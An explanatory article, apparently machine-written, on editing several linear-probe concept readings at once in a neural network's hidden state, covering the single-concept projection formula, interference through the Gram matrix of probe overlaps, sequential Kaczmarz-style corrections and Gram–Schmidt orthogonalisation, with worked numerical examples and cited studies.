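# Editing several probed concepts at once in a single hidden state

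## Hidden states, concept probes and the edit of a single concept

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which passes a list of numbers to the next. Researchers can often recover recognisable concepts from these numbers, such as whether a sentence is toxic or whether an X-ray shows fluid in the lungs. Concept editing changes the numbers until a recovered concept takes a chosen value, then runs the rest of the network as usual, without retraining. Researchers have used it to correct image classifiers, make language models less toxic and stop captioning models from describing objects that are not in the picture.

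A one-line formula is enough to edit one concept. Editing several at once is harder because the network stores them all in the same list of numbers, so changing one usually changes the others.

### Reading a concept

A hidden state h is the list of d numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input. A language model has one hidden state per layer for each token (a word or a piece of one), and d is typically several thousand.

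In *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024) imagine a doctor who disagrees with a chest X-ray classifier about clinical concepts like edema (here, fluid in the lungs) or fracture and wants to correct it. In their experiments, the classifier predicts only whether the X-ray shows any finding at all, and 13 other attributes from radiologists' reports serve as the concepts. The classifier therefore has no edema output that the doctor could correct directly.

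A linear concept probe fills the gap. Someone collects hidden states for X-rays with and without edema and fits a logistic regression to tell the two groups apart. The fit gives a weight vector w with d entries, called the probe direction, and a single offset b. The probe's reading of a hidden state is

w·h + b

where w·h means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−reading)), converts the reading into a probability: a reading of 0 becomes 50%, a reading of 3 becomes 95%, and −2 becomes 12%. The states with a reading of exactly 0 form the decision boundary. This is a flat surface, or hyperplane, and w stands perpendicular to it. Moving h along w changes the reading as fast as possible, while moving it parallel to the boundary does not change the reading at all. A second probe, with its own weights and offset, reads fracture from the same h.

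Two details of the training matter later for editing. First, in *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) rescale every entry of the hidden state to a common spread before fitting, so the fitted weights apply to the rescaled numbers. They then divide each weight by the spread of its entry and adjust the offset to match. Without this conversion, an edit would move the hidden state in the wrong direction. Second, training needs a penalty on large weights. With thousands of entries and few examples, a hyperplane can often separate the two groups perfectly, and plain logistic regression then has no finite best answer because larger weights always fit a little better. The penalty fixes this, but it also makes the scale of the readings depend partly on the penalty, so a reading of 3 on one probe may not mean the same strength as a 3 on another.

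### The smallest edit that sets one reading

Suppose the doctor sees no edema. She wants an edited state h' whose edema reading equals a target value t, say −2. Infinitely many states have this reading, and the natural choice is the one closest to the original h.

To find it, write h' = h + δ. The edit δ has to make up the shortfall, which is the target minus the current reading:

w·δ = t − w·h − b

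Any δ splits into a part along w, which we can write αw, and a part perpendicular to w. The perpendicular part adds length to the edit and does nothing for the reading, so the shortest edit leaves it out. That leaves α‖w‖² = t − w·h − b, where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and therefore

h' = h + (t − w·h − b) w / ‖w‖²

The states with reading t form a hyperplane parallel to the decision boundary, and the formula projects h orthogonally onto it. This moves h a distance equal to the absolute difference between its original reading and t, divided by ‖w‖.

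As a toy example, let the hidden state be h = (1, 2, 0.5), and let the edema probe have w = (3, 0, 4) and b = −2. The reading is 3 + 0 + 2 − 2 = 3, or a 95% probability of edema. The target is −2, so the reading must change by −5. Since ‖w‖² = 9 + 16 = 25, the edit is −5/25 = −0.2 times w, which is (−0.6, 0, −0.8), and the new state is h' = (0.4, 2, −0.3). Its reading is 1.2 + 0 − 1.2 − 2 = −2. The edit moves the state a distance of 1.

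The same formula appears in the literature under several names. *LiSeCo* (Cheng and Amo Alonso, 2024) proves it as a theorem for language models, with an allowed range in place of a single target. If the reading lies outside the range, the edit projects the hidden state onto the nearer edge. Otherwise the edit is zero. *Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a target probability p and converts it to a target reading t = ln(p/(1 − p)).

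### Overwriting a bottleneck entry

The doctor's request needs no geometry in a concept bottleneck model. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived and studied this kind of network, in which one layer has exactly one entry per concept. Training pushes each entry to match its concept, and the network computes its final answer from those entries alone. A person who disagrees with an entry overwrites it. The paper tested this on knee X-rays that radiologists had graded for arthritis, using ten clinical concepts. Replacing just two predicted concepts with their true values cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 3.

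Koh and colleagues also overwrite several entries at once, and these edits don't interfere with each other. The diagrams in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) show that such a model predicts each concept from its own single entry. Edema has one entry and fracture another, so overwriting the first leaves the second unchanged. If the probe direction for edema is (1, 0, 0, …), the projection formula likewise replaces only the first entry.

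An ordinary network has no such slots. In the toy state, a fracture probe with weights (0, 2, 1) and offset −3 gives 4 + 0.5 − 3 = 1.5, or 82%, before the edema edit and 4 − 0.3 − 3 = 0.7, or 67%, after it. The edit was meant to change only edema, but it lowered the third entry, which both probes use, so both readings fell. How far the fracture reading moves depends on the overlap between the two probe directions.

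Giving each concept its own slot does not guarantee that correcting the entries will improve the final prediction. When Koh and colleagues trained a bottleneck with too little weight on concept accuracy, replacing its entries with the true values made the final predictions slightly worse. In ordinary networks, they saw no clear way to edit the hidden state so that only one concept changes, even with a good probe.

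Laguna and colleagues train a probe on the hidden state, use iterative optimisation to find a nearby state that gives the requested concept values, and run the rest of the network from there. Supplying true concept values this way improved ordinary networks' predictions on animal photographs. It did not improve predictions on chest X-rays, at least until the researchers fine-tuned the networks to respond to such edits. They suspect that the original X-ray networks did not rely much on those concepts. I think this is the most important caution about the approach, because an edit can set the edema reading to exactly the value the doctor wants without improving the diagnosis.

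### Probe directions and steering vectors

The projection formula adds a multiple of w to the hidden state. But w was trained to detect the concept, and a direction that detects a concept well may not be a good one to add. Much work on language models therefore adds a steering vector u instead, most often the average hidden state of examples with the concept minus the average of examples without it.

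The probe's weights w and the difference of averages u can point in different directions. Suppose one entry of a hidden state rises with both edema and the exposure of the X-ray film, while a second entry rises with exposure only. The best probe subtracts the second entry from the first to cancel the exposure, so w = (1, −1). Edema changes only the first entry, so u = (1, 0). To raise the reading by 1, the projection formula adds (0.5, −0.5). This is the shortest edit that does so, but it lowers the second entry, which edema does not affect. Adding (1, 0) gives the same reading with a longer edit that looks more like a real case of edema.

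Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, measured the gap between probing and steering directions in three language models. They compared a range of directions, from a detector that corrects for the spread within each class to the difference between the class averages, at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. For truthfulness, the best detector shifted the models' preference for true answers only 21 to 64% as much as the difference of averages did. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well, which they attribute largely to using different texts for probing and steering. They computed their detectors from a formula, so the exact figures may not apply to trained logistic probes.

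*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) also compares a vector found by direct optimisation, without a classifier or class averages. A more general reason for caution about probe directions is that linear probes often find features that play no causal part in what the model does, according to *Line of Sight* (2025), a study of models that process images and text.

Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) raise a mathematical objection to the projection formula in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*. A probe is a rule for turning states into numbers, so it is a different kind of object from a state. Adding one to the other is valid only if ordinary straight-line distance is the right way to compare states, which the formula assumes.

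### Setting a reading and pushing it

The direction of an edit and its size are separate choices. Many steering methods add αu with the same strength α every time, which shifts the reading by α(w·u) whatever the starting reading. An edit that lowers the edema reading by 5 takes a state from 3 to −2, as intended, but also takes a state from −1 to −6. Cheng and Amo Alonso call this kind of fixed edit steering, and reserve the word "control" for edits that guarantee a reading within a stated range. A steering vector can also set the reading to exactly t, by adding u multiplied by (t − w·h − b)/(w·u), provided w·u is not zero.

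Using a calculated strength, the better of Zhang and colleagues' two versions lowered the average toxicity score of Llama-2-7b-chat from 0.181 to 0.088 on the 1,000 most toxic prompts in their test. A rival method with a fixed strength lowered it to 0.162. The rival also gets its direction in a different way, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of the gain came from calculating the strength.

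Jana, Mittal and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering*, apply the projection to models that describe images. They take their reading from the model's attention to the image rather than from a trained probe, and correct the hidden state only when that reading drops below a threshold. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of captions that mentioned at least one absent object fell from 47.8% to 40.0%. A method that intervenes at every word reached 44.3%, and in one case it added a giraffe statue and a boat to a caption that had been correct. With Qwen-VL-Chat, a third method lowered the share to 31.0%, compared with 40.8% for the projection, but its captions also left out more of the objects that were present.

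### What an edit of several concepts has to do

Suppose the doctor now has two corrections to make, no edema and a definite fracture, and agrees with the network on 11 other concepts. Her edit must meet three requirements.

1. It must hit every target. For each corrected concept i, the new reading w_i·h' + b_i has to equal its target value t_i.
2. It must leave the other readings alone. For each held concept j, w_j·h' has to equal w_j·h. This will not happen by itself: *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) notes that concepts nearly orthogonal to a steering vector may stay put, while concepts entangled with the target can move.
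3. It must stay close to the original state, so that ‖h' − h‖ is as small as the first two demands allow.

The third demand, that the edited state stay close to the original, matters for two reasons. First, a hidden state usually has far more entries than there are probes, so many states can satisfy the first two demands, including some unlike any the network produces from a real X-ray. The later layers learned from states that real inputs produce, and there is little reason to expect sensible output from them on other states. Cheng and Amo Alonso use closeness as a stand-in for text quality on much the same grounds. Second, holding the other readings fixed protects only the concepts that have a trained probe. For everything else in the X-ray, the doctor can rely only on the edit being small.

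## How correcting one concept changes the readings of others

Lowering the edema reading by 5 in the toy state also lowered the fracture reading by 0.8. The doctor can predict this side effect before editing, because it depends only on the two probe directions and the size of the correction.

### The cross-effect of one correction

To change reading i by Δ, the projection formula adds Δw_i/‖w_i‖² to the hidden state. Probe j reads the same hidden state, so its reading changes too:

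change in reading j = Δ (w_j·w_i) / ‖w_i‖²

For edema, w_i = (3, 0, 4), and for fracture, w_j = (0, 2, 1). Their inner product is 4 and ‖w_i‖² is 25, so lowering the edema reading by 5 changes the fracture reading by −5 × 4/25 = −0.8. The formula doesn't include the offsets or the hidden state, so a correction of a given size has the same side effect on every X-ray.

Lowering the edema reading by 1 lowers the fracture reading by 0.16, but lowering the fracture reading by 1 lowers the edema reading by 0.8. The fracture probe has smaller weights, so changing its reading takes a longer edit, and the edema probe has larger weights, so its reading responds more to that edit. The cosine of the angle between the two probe directions is 0.36 in both cases. Because the training penalty partly determines the size of the weights, it also partly determines how unequal the side effects look.

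If an edit along a steering vector u changes reading i by Δ, it changes reading j by Δ(w_j·u)/(w_i·u), where w_i and w_j are the probes' weight vectors. The effect on reading j depends on w_j·u, so even when the steering vectors for two concepts are orthogonal, an edit along one can change the other concept's reading.

### Adding several corrections together

To remove the lengths of the weight vectors from what follows, we divide each probe's weights, offset and target value by its ‖w‖. This leaves every hyperplane where it was and gives each probe direction length 1, so the cross-effect becomes Δ times the overlap.

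The obvious way to correct several concepts is a summed correction: work out each single-concept correction from the original state, then add them all up. Let the rows of a matrix W be the probe directions, and let r list the shortfalls, with zero for every held reading. The summed correction is then Wᵀr, and it changes the readings by

W Wᵀ r = G r

G is the Gram matrix, the table of all inner products between probe directions. When the directions have unit length, its diagonal entries are 1 and its other entries are the overlaps between different directions. The doctor asks for the readings to change by r, but they change by G r. The two are equal for every r only if all the directions are orthogonal.

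An example with two probes shows the problem. Let w1 = (1, 0) and w2 = (0.8, 0.6), which are unit vectors with a dot product of 0.8. The hidden state is (0, 0) and the offsets are zero, so both readings start at zero.

| Requested readings | Summed correction | Readings after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | (1.8, 0.6) | 1.8 and 1.8 |
| 1 and −1 | (0.2, −0.6) | 0.2 and −0.2 |
| 1, with the other held at 0 | (1, 0) | 1 and 0.8 |

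Applied alone, each correction brings its concept's reading exactly to the target. When both corrections are applied and both targets are 1, each correction also raises the other reading by 0.8, so both readings overshoot to 1.8. When the targets are 1 and −1, each correction undoes 80% of the other, leaving readings of only 0.2 and −0.2. In the last row, the held reading is already at its target, so the sum includes no correction for it, and the other concept's correction moves it to 0.8.

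No single edit strength works for both requests. Dividing the edit by 1.8 corrects the overshoot when both concepts are raised, but raising one and lowering the other requires five times the original edit. A strength tuned for raising both would therefore produce only a ninth of the requested change when one is raised and the other lowered. A negative overlap reverses the problem. At −0.8, raising both concepts produces too small a change, and raising one while lowering the other produces too large a change.

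Small overlaps also add up. If every pair among 13 probes has an overlap of 0.1 and every shortfall is 1, each reading changes by 1 + 12 × 0.1 = 2.2. If some overlaps are positive and others negative, some side effects cancel.

Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, derive the same matrix, G, by modelling a hidden state as a sum of features. Features are properties of the input that the network encodes, each with its own unit-length direction. Reading the features along those directions gives G times their true strengths. If an edit strengthens one feature by δ, the squared changes in the other features' readings add up to δ² times the sum of its squared overlaps with them. In the two-probe example with δ = 1, that is 0.64.

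### Overlap in the network's own representation

One reason directions overlap is that a hidden state with d entries has room for at most d mutually orthogonal directions, and networks seem to encode more features than that. Researchers call this superposition. With more than d features, at least one pair of directions must overlap, though not every feature has to, according to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026).

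Having more directions than dimensions forces only small overlaps. Miller and colleagues cite the Welch bound, a mathematical lower bound on the overlap among a set of directions. For 65,536 directions in 4,096 dimensions, the root-mean-square overlap must be at least about 0.015, so crowding alone doesn't explain an overlap of 0.8. A doctor with 13 probes has thousands of dimensions available, so the number of probes doesn't prevent them from being orthogonal.

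A likelier explanation is that the concepts tend to occur together in the data. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress and then reconstruct a list of which of 10,000 words occur in a passage of Wikipedia text. The reconstructed value for a word combines the word's own signal with a contribution from every other word present, weighted by the inner product of the two words' directions. "December" and "Christmas" often appear together, so giving them overlapping directions lets one help to reconstruct the other. Related words formed clear clusters when the network had only 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and came back when the researchers added weight decay, a training penalty on large weights.

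These networks are far simpler than a language model, but they show that overlap can be useful to a network. Prieto and colleagues also found the months arranged in a circle, as others had found in language models.

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in image classifiers. In *Explaining Explainability*, they trained classifiers on synthetic pictures of coloured shapes and fitted linear probes to the hidden states. When colours and shapes occurred in every combination equally often, the probe directions for "red" and "triangle" had no positive overlap. When triangles were the only red shapes, the directions overlapped slightly. When red and triangle always occurred together, the directions were nearly as similar as two fits of the same concept. Directions for mutually exclusive colours often had negative overlaps, so raising "red" along its probe direction would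 also lower "blue" and "green". The probes' negative examples resembled the classifiers' training pictures, so some of the increase in overlap may have come from the probe data.

### Overlap that comes from fitting the probes

The overlap between two probes can differ from the overlap between the two concepts' directions in the network, and can even have the opposite sign. Suppose the network represents two concepts along the directions from the example, so that h = f1 (1, 0) + f2 (0.8, 0.6), where f1 and f2 are the strengths of the concepts. A probe that recovers f1 exactly must be orthogonal to the second direction, so its weights are (1, −4/3). The exact probe for f2 has the weights (0, 5/3). The network's directions overlap by 0.8, and the probe directions overlap by −0.8.

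The effect on the second reading depends on the direction of the edit. Adding the network's own direction (1, 0) raises the first reading by 1 and leaves the second unchanged, while raising the first reading by the same amount along its probe direction lowers the second by 0.8.

Trained probes are rarely this exact, partly because the penalty on large weights tends to spread their weight over correlated cues. Suppose a network keeps two concepts in two separate entries of the hidden state, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and the entries have a correlation of 0.8 in the training data. We fit a probe for each concept by least squares, adding a penalty of λ times the squared length of the weights to the average squared error. With no penalty, each probe uses only its own entry and the overlap is zero. With λ = 0.1 the overlap is 0.34, and with λ = 1 it is 0.87. The network is the same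 in all three cases, but the penalised probes also put weight on the other concept's entry, using it as evidence for their own.

The choice of penalty also affects how reproducible a direction is. Gao and colleagues repeatedly dropped a random fifth of the training examples and refitted probes for the same concept. Across their language models and datasets, the median similarity between refits, averaged over layers, was 0.90 when they tuned the penalty and 0.81 when they fixed it in advance. They did not measure overlap between different concepts, but if one probe direction changes this much when some examples are removed, the angle between two probe directions will also depend on the examples.

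Steering vectors built from class averages pick up correlated concepts even when the fit includes no penalty term. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, using photographs of celebrities. They added a timestamp to some photographs, and a white box to half of those with a timestamp and a tenth of those without. Even if the network represented the two marks as orthogonal vectors of equal length, the average state with a timestamp minus the average without one would include 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 of the box vector. Their method for fitting concept vectors amounts to taking this difference of averages. When they used the resulting timestamp vector to suppress the timestamp, the classifier's accuracy on clean photographs fell significantly.

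The same thing happened with ordinary concepts. Adding their "necktie" vector inside an image generator gave people neckties, but also moustaches and glasses. The researchers then refitted the vectors with an extra penalty on overlap. The new vectors were almost orthogonal and separated most concepts about as well as before. The new necktie vector added a necktie with much less change to the rest of the face, though the evidence for this is a handful of generated pictures. The timestamp test gives firmer support, because the refitted vector suppressed the timestamp while accuracy on clean photographs stayed good.

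The refit did not change the network, so the network had not forced the vectors to overlap. This doesn't prove that the network stores neckties and moustaches separately. With so many dimensions, many different directions can separate a concept reasonably well, and too strong an overlap penalty produced orthogonal vectors that no longer identified their concepts.

The choice of negative examples, those without the concept, can also change the overlaps. Nicolson and colleagues fitted probes for clinical concepts to a skin-cancer classifier, using as negatives either random images or images that experts had labelled as lacking the feature. With the expert-labelled negatives, concepts with opposite meanings were often the most similar. For example, "regular vascular structures" had a positive overlap with only one other concept, "irregular vascular structures", at 0.11. This pattern disappeared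 with random negatives. The researchers suspect that the opposites looked alike because they shared negative examples. The probes were only about 50 to 75% accurate, so their directions are not very reliable with either type of negative.

To test where the overlap between the probes comes from, the doctor can collect X-rays in which edema and fracture occur independently, refit both probes on the same network, and see whether the overlap shrinks. If it does, much of the overlap came from the examples. If it persists across several such fits, the network is a more likely source, though the penalty on the weights can still contribute.

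### How often concepts are active together

This report has so far used the standard geometric definition of interference, under which two features interfere whenever their directions are not orthogonal (*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, 2026). In *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, Costa and Tolooshams (2026) argue that angles alone are not enough to describe interference, because two features with overlapping directions cause no trouble on ordinary inputs if they never occur together.

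*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* includes an extreme case in which two features share a single number, which one raises by 1 and the other lowers by 1. A simple nonlinear decoder can recover both features unless they are present together and cancel out. If each is present independently in 1% of inputs, they cancel out in about one of every 10,000 inputs, so the network loses very little by letting them overlap completely.

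Costa and Tolooshams study sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that learn to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions chosen from a long list. Write d_i for the unit-length direction of feature i and z_i for its strength on a given input, which is never negative. The effective interference between features i and j is

I_ij = (d_i·d_j) × the average of z_i z_j over all inputs

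The effective interference between two features equals their overlap, times the share of inputs on which both are active, times the average product of their strengths on those inputs. Suppose that average product is 4. A pair with an overlap of 0.8 that is active together on 1% of inputs has an effective interference of 0.032. A pair with an overlap of 0.1 that is active together on half of all inputs has an effective interference of 0.2, about six times as much. Ranking pairs by overlap alone gives the right order only under restrictive conditions, for example if the average product of strengths over all inputs is the same for every pair.

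Several kinds of sparse autoencoder were trained on hidden states from Pythia-160M, a small language model. During training, the squared overlap across all their directions rose, while the squared effective interference fell from its peak. In the most constrained design, which uses the same directions to detect features and to rebuild the state, features that were often strongly active together became nearly orthogonal, though other pairs could still overlap.

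When features had separate directions for detecting and rebuilding, those that were often active together could keep a positive overlap in the rebuilt state. Their detecting directions became nearly orthogonal to the other features' rebuilding directions. Similarly, each of the exact probes for f1 and f2 is unaffected by the other concept's direction in the network, even though the two concepts' directions overlap.

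A positive value of the measure means that two features reinforce each other in the rebuilt state, and a negative value means that they partly cancel. Costa and Tolooshams stress that neither sign shows whether the interaction helps or harms the network's behaviour. They also work with features discovered by an autoencoder, which may not match concepts a person would name.

For editing, the more important limit is that effective interference is an average over ordinary inputs, and an edited state is not an ordinary input. The cross-effect formula contains no frequencies, so if the edema and fracture probes overlap by 0.8, raising one reading by 1 raises the other by 0.8, even if no patient in the data had both conditions. An edit can also create a combination that the network has rarely handled. In the example of two features sharing one number, trying to raise both at once creates the case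 in which they cancel. The Gram matrix is therefore the right tool for predicting how the readings will change, while co-activation may help explain which of those changes the rest of the network can tolerate.

Miller and colleagues tested whether reducing overlap between a language model's features makes edits cleaner. They trained a sparse autoencoder with a penalty on overlap, inserted it halfway through Gemma 2 2B, and fine-tuned the model around it. They then swapped the feature for one man's name with the feature for another while the model solved maths word problems. The new name appeared in about 75% of answers with the strictest penalty, compared with 62% without one, and the model solved about as many problems correctly.

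But the side effects did not shrink steadily as the penalty grew. On a measure of how far the mix of active features shifted after a swap (lower is better), the model scored 0.222 with no penalty, 0.254 and 0.235 with the two weaker penalties, and 0.214 with the strictest. The task was forgiving, because changing a name in a word problem doesn't change the arithmetic. The method also requires fine-tuning the language model itself, which the doctor hoped to avoid.

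## Correcting concepts one after another

A summed correction computes every step from the original hidden state, so no step allows for what the others do. The obvious remedy is to take turns: correct edema, read fracture again from the new state, then correct fracture by whatever is still missing. With probe directions of length 1, the step for concept i in this sequential correction is

h ← h + (t_i − w_i·h − b_i) w_i

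The arrow means that the right-hand side replaces h. The projection formula is the same as for a single concept, except that h is now the state produced by the previous step.

### One pass through the concepts

We again use the probes w1 = (1, 0) and w2 = (0.8, 0.6), with h = (0, 0) and targets of 1 for concept 1 and −1 for concept 2.

1. Concept 1 is short by 1, so the first step adds (1, 0). The readings are now 1 and 0.8.
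2. Concept 2 reads 0.8 and should read −1, so the second step adds −1.8 × (0.8, 0.6) = (−1.44, −1.08). The state is now (−0.44, −1.08), and the readings are −0.44 and −1.

Concept 2 is now exactly at its target, but concept 1 is 1.44 below its target, compared with 1 below before the edits.

In the reverse order, the first step adds (−0.8, −0.6), which gives readings of −0.8 and −1. Concept 1's reading is then 1.8 below its target, so the second step adds (1.8, 0). This brings the state to (1, −0.6), with readings of 1 and 0.44. The same request therefore gives two positive readings in this order and two negative ones in the other.

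For two concepts with shortfalls r1 and r2 and an overlap of c, the first step raises the second reading by c·r1. The second step then only needs to be r2 − c·r1, and it shifts the first reading by c(r2 − c·r1). With an overlap of 0.8 and both targets at 1, so that both shortfalls are 1, this shift is 0.8 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.16. The error in the first reading is therefore much smaller when the two corrections have the same sign.

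| Requested readings | Concept 1 first | Concept 2 first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1 | −0.44 and −1 | 1 and 0.44 |
| 1 and 1 | 1.16 and 1 | 1 and 1.16 |
| 1, with the other held at 0 | 0.36 and 0 | 1 and 0.8 |

The last row shows a problem for a doctor who wants to hold 11 readings fixed. If she corrects concept 1 and then restores the held reading, the restoration undoes 64% of her correction. If she starts with the held concept, that step changes nothing because its reading is already at its target, and correcting concept 1 then moves that reading to 0.8.

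With many probes, the concepts corrected earliest drift furthest. Suppose 13 probes all overlap by 0.1 and every shortfall is 1. A single sequential pass leaves the first concept at 1.65, the seventh at 1.22 and the last at exactly 1. This is a clear improvement on the summed correction, which left every reading at 2.2, but the errors now depend on the order of the list, which may be arbitrary. Order may not matter much in practice. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) reports only a tiny difference between steering a trait first and steering it second.

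### Why causal interventions can go in either order

Causal modelling has a similar-sounding operation, called an intervention, that does not have this problem. A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes it from other variables and outside influences. An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a constant. *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator* (Makhija, 2026) proves that in models without causal loops, two interventions that share no variables give the same model in either order.

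Suppose B equals A plus a disturbance, and C equals 2B. Setting A to 1 and B to 7, in either order, gives A = 1, B = 7 and C = 14. A normally influences B, but fixing B at 7 removes that influence, so a later change to A doesn't change B.

Correcting a reading does not cut it off from later edits, so the next edema correction can still change the fracture reading. Makhija shows that when two causal interventions target the same variable, the later value replaces the earlier one. The same happens with two copies of one probe. Orthogonal probes behave like separate variables, and most real pairs will lie between these extremes.

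### Repeating the cycle

After one pass in the first order, the doctor can repeat the corrections in the same order. Concept 1 is short by 1.44. Correcting it raises reading 2 by 0.8 × 1.44 = 1.152, and correcting reading 2 then lowers reading 1 by 0.8 × 1.152 = 0.9216. This leaves concept 1 with 0.8² = 0.64 of its previous error, and every later cycle multiplies the error by 0.64 again.

| Cycles completed | Hidden state | Reading 1 | Reading 2 |
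|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−0.44, −1.08) | −0.44 | −1 |
| 2 | (0.08, −1.77) | 0.08 | −1 |
| 3 | (0.41, −2.21) | 0.41 | −1 |
| 5 | (0.76, −2.68) | 0.76 | −1 |
| 13 | (0.99, −2.99) | 0.99 | −1 |

It takes 13 cycles to bring the error below 0.01. When both targets are 1, eight are enough, because the first pass leaves an error of only 0.16. None of this requires running the network, since the readings depend only on h and the fixed probes. (Iterative nullspace projection, a method for erasing a concept, also projects repeatedly but fits a new probe each time.)

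This procedure is Kaczmarz's method for solving linear equations, published in 1937. Each target is one equation, w_i·h + b_i = t_i, and each step solves one equation exactly without taking the others into account. The first medical CT scanner used the method to reconstruct images from X-ray measurements, as Yu and Diakonikolas (2026) note in *Tight Convergence Bounds for the Classical Kaczmarz Method*. They also analyze two equations with the same directions as in this example, but with a general overlap c, and find that the error is multiplied by c² each cycle.

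In two dimensions, the states that meet a target form a line, and the lines for the two targets cross at (1, −3). Each step after the first moves the state from one line to the nearest point on the other, which multiplies its distance from the crossing point by 0.8. That distance is 3 after the first step, 2.4 after the second and 1.92 after the third. A cycle has two steps, so it multiplies the distance by 0.8² = 0.64.

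If at least one state meets all the targets, the method converges from any starting state to the solution closest to that state. As with a single concept, the solution is the closest one because every step adds a multiple of some probe direction, so the total edit has no component perpendicular to all of them. The order of the concepts can still affect how fast the method converges, but not which solution it reaches. According to *Single Projection Kaczmarz Extended Algorithms* (2015), Kaczmarz's own proof covered only systems with as many equations as unknowns and a unique solution.

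### How many cycles it takes

With two probes, the overlap between them determines how quickly the error shrinks. At an overlap of 0.1, each cycle after the first cuts the error a hundredfold. At 0.99, it takes about 115 cycles to cut the error tenfold, and more than 260 to bring the probe readings within 0.01 of targets of 1 and −1.

With three or more probes, pairwise overlaps can be misleading about how quickly the error shrinks. Yu and Diakonikolas construct three directions that lie almost in one plane, about 120 degrees apart, so that they nearly sum to zero. In one example, every pair has an overlap of −0.485. A cycle of corrections would remove about 76% of the error for two probes with that overlap, but it can remove as little as 6% for these three, because any two of the readings nearly determine the third.

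Their general bound captures both effects. Let S be the sum of the squared overlaps over all pairs, and let μ be the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the Gram matrix, which approaches zero as one direction comes close to being a combination of the others. Each cycle multiplies the squared distance to the solution by at most

S / (S + μ)

For the 13 probes that all overlap by 0.1, S = 78 × 0.01 = 0.78 and μ = 0.9, so the squared distance at least halves every cycle. In the three-probe case, S is similar (about 0.71) but μ is only 0.03, so the bound guarantees a reduction of just 4% per cycle. If all the directions are orthogonal, S is zero and one cycle reduces the distance to zero.

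### When no state meets every target

Suppose two teams each train an edema probe and arrive at the same direction and offset, and the doctor asks for a reading of 1 on one probe and −1 on the other. No state satisfies both requests, because the probes always give the same reading. The first correction sets that reading to 1, the second sets it to −1, and repeating the corrections makes it alternate between the two values forever.

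Larger inconsistent systems behave in much the same way. The states settle into a repeating loop, with one state for each equation, a result that *Single Projection Kaczmarz Extended Algorithms* traces to Tanabe in 1971. Wherever the doctor stops, the last concept she corrected will match its target exactly, so checking only that reading would never reveal the conflict. A better sign of conflict is that the other errors level off well above zero, although very slow convergence can look like this for a while.

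Taking only a fraction of each step makes the loop smaller. In the two-team example, taking one tenth of each step leaves the reading swinging between about 0.05 and −0.05. *Algorithms and Convergence Results of Projection Methods for Inconsistent Feasibility Problems* (Censor and Zaknoon, 2018) reviews a 1983 proof that the loop shrinks toward a least-squares compromise between the targets as the fraction approaches zero. In the example, that compromise is a reading of 0.

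### Removing the overlap in a single pass

Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation removes from each direction its components along all the earlier ones, so later steps do not change earlier readings. The first direction stays (1, 0). The second becomes (0.8, 0.6) − 0.8 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.6), or (0, 1) after rescaling to length 1, and moving along it cannot change reading 1.

The result depends on how the editor chooses the size of the second step. One way is to keep measuring concept 2 with its original probe. After the first step that probe reads 0.8, and each unit of movement along (0, 1) raises the reading by 0.6, so reaching the target of −1 takes −1.8/0.6 = −3 units. The state is then (1, −3), which meets both targets. This takes one pass, while Kaczmarz's method only approaches the same point. Starting with concept 2 also leads to this state.

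Treating (0, 1) as concept 2's own direction and moving the requested −1 along it gives the state (1, −1), with readings of 1 and 0.2. In the reverse order, the same shortcut gives readings of −0.2 and −1. Either way, the concept corrected first reaches its target and the other misses by 1.2. This happens because the second concept is corrected only along the part of its direction left over after the first's is removed, with no compensation for the first correction's effect on the second reading.

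*Symmetric orthogonalization and probabilistic weights in resource quantification* (2025) compares Gram–Schmidt with Löwdin's symmetric method, which does not depend on the order of the vectors. For two vectors, Löwdin's method turns both by the same angle until they are perpendicular. Used with the same shortcut, it treats the two concepts equally but leaves readings of 0.45 and −0.45, so both now miss their targets.

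Even with the correct step size, the first concept has priority when the probes are nearly redundant. At an overlap of 0.99, the part of w2 left after the subtraction has a length of only 0.14, so changing the second reading by 1 takes a step of about 7. If the editor limits how far the state may move, the correction to concept 2 is the one that falls short. If the two probes are identical, the subtraction leaves nothing, and the editor cannot correct concept 2 at all.

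### A parallel from merging models

I know of no equally direct comparison on hidden states, but *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging* (Xia, 2026) provides one for network weights. Model merging combines several fine-tuned copies of a network into one by adding their weight changes to the original. Xia merged eight copies of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Each copy had been fine-tuned for a different image-classification task. The weight changes interfere when they act on the same directions in the hidden states that a layer receives.

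The sequential version goes through the tasks in order and removes the components of each task's weight change that lie along the main directions of earlier tasks. The joint version removes the components along the main directions of all seven other tasks. With eight main directions per task in every weight matrix, the sequential merge averaged 69.64% accuracy and the joint merge averaged 88.03%.

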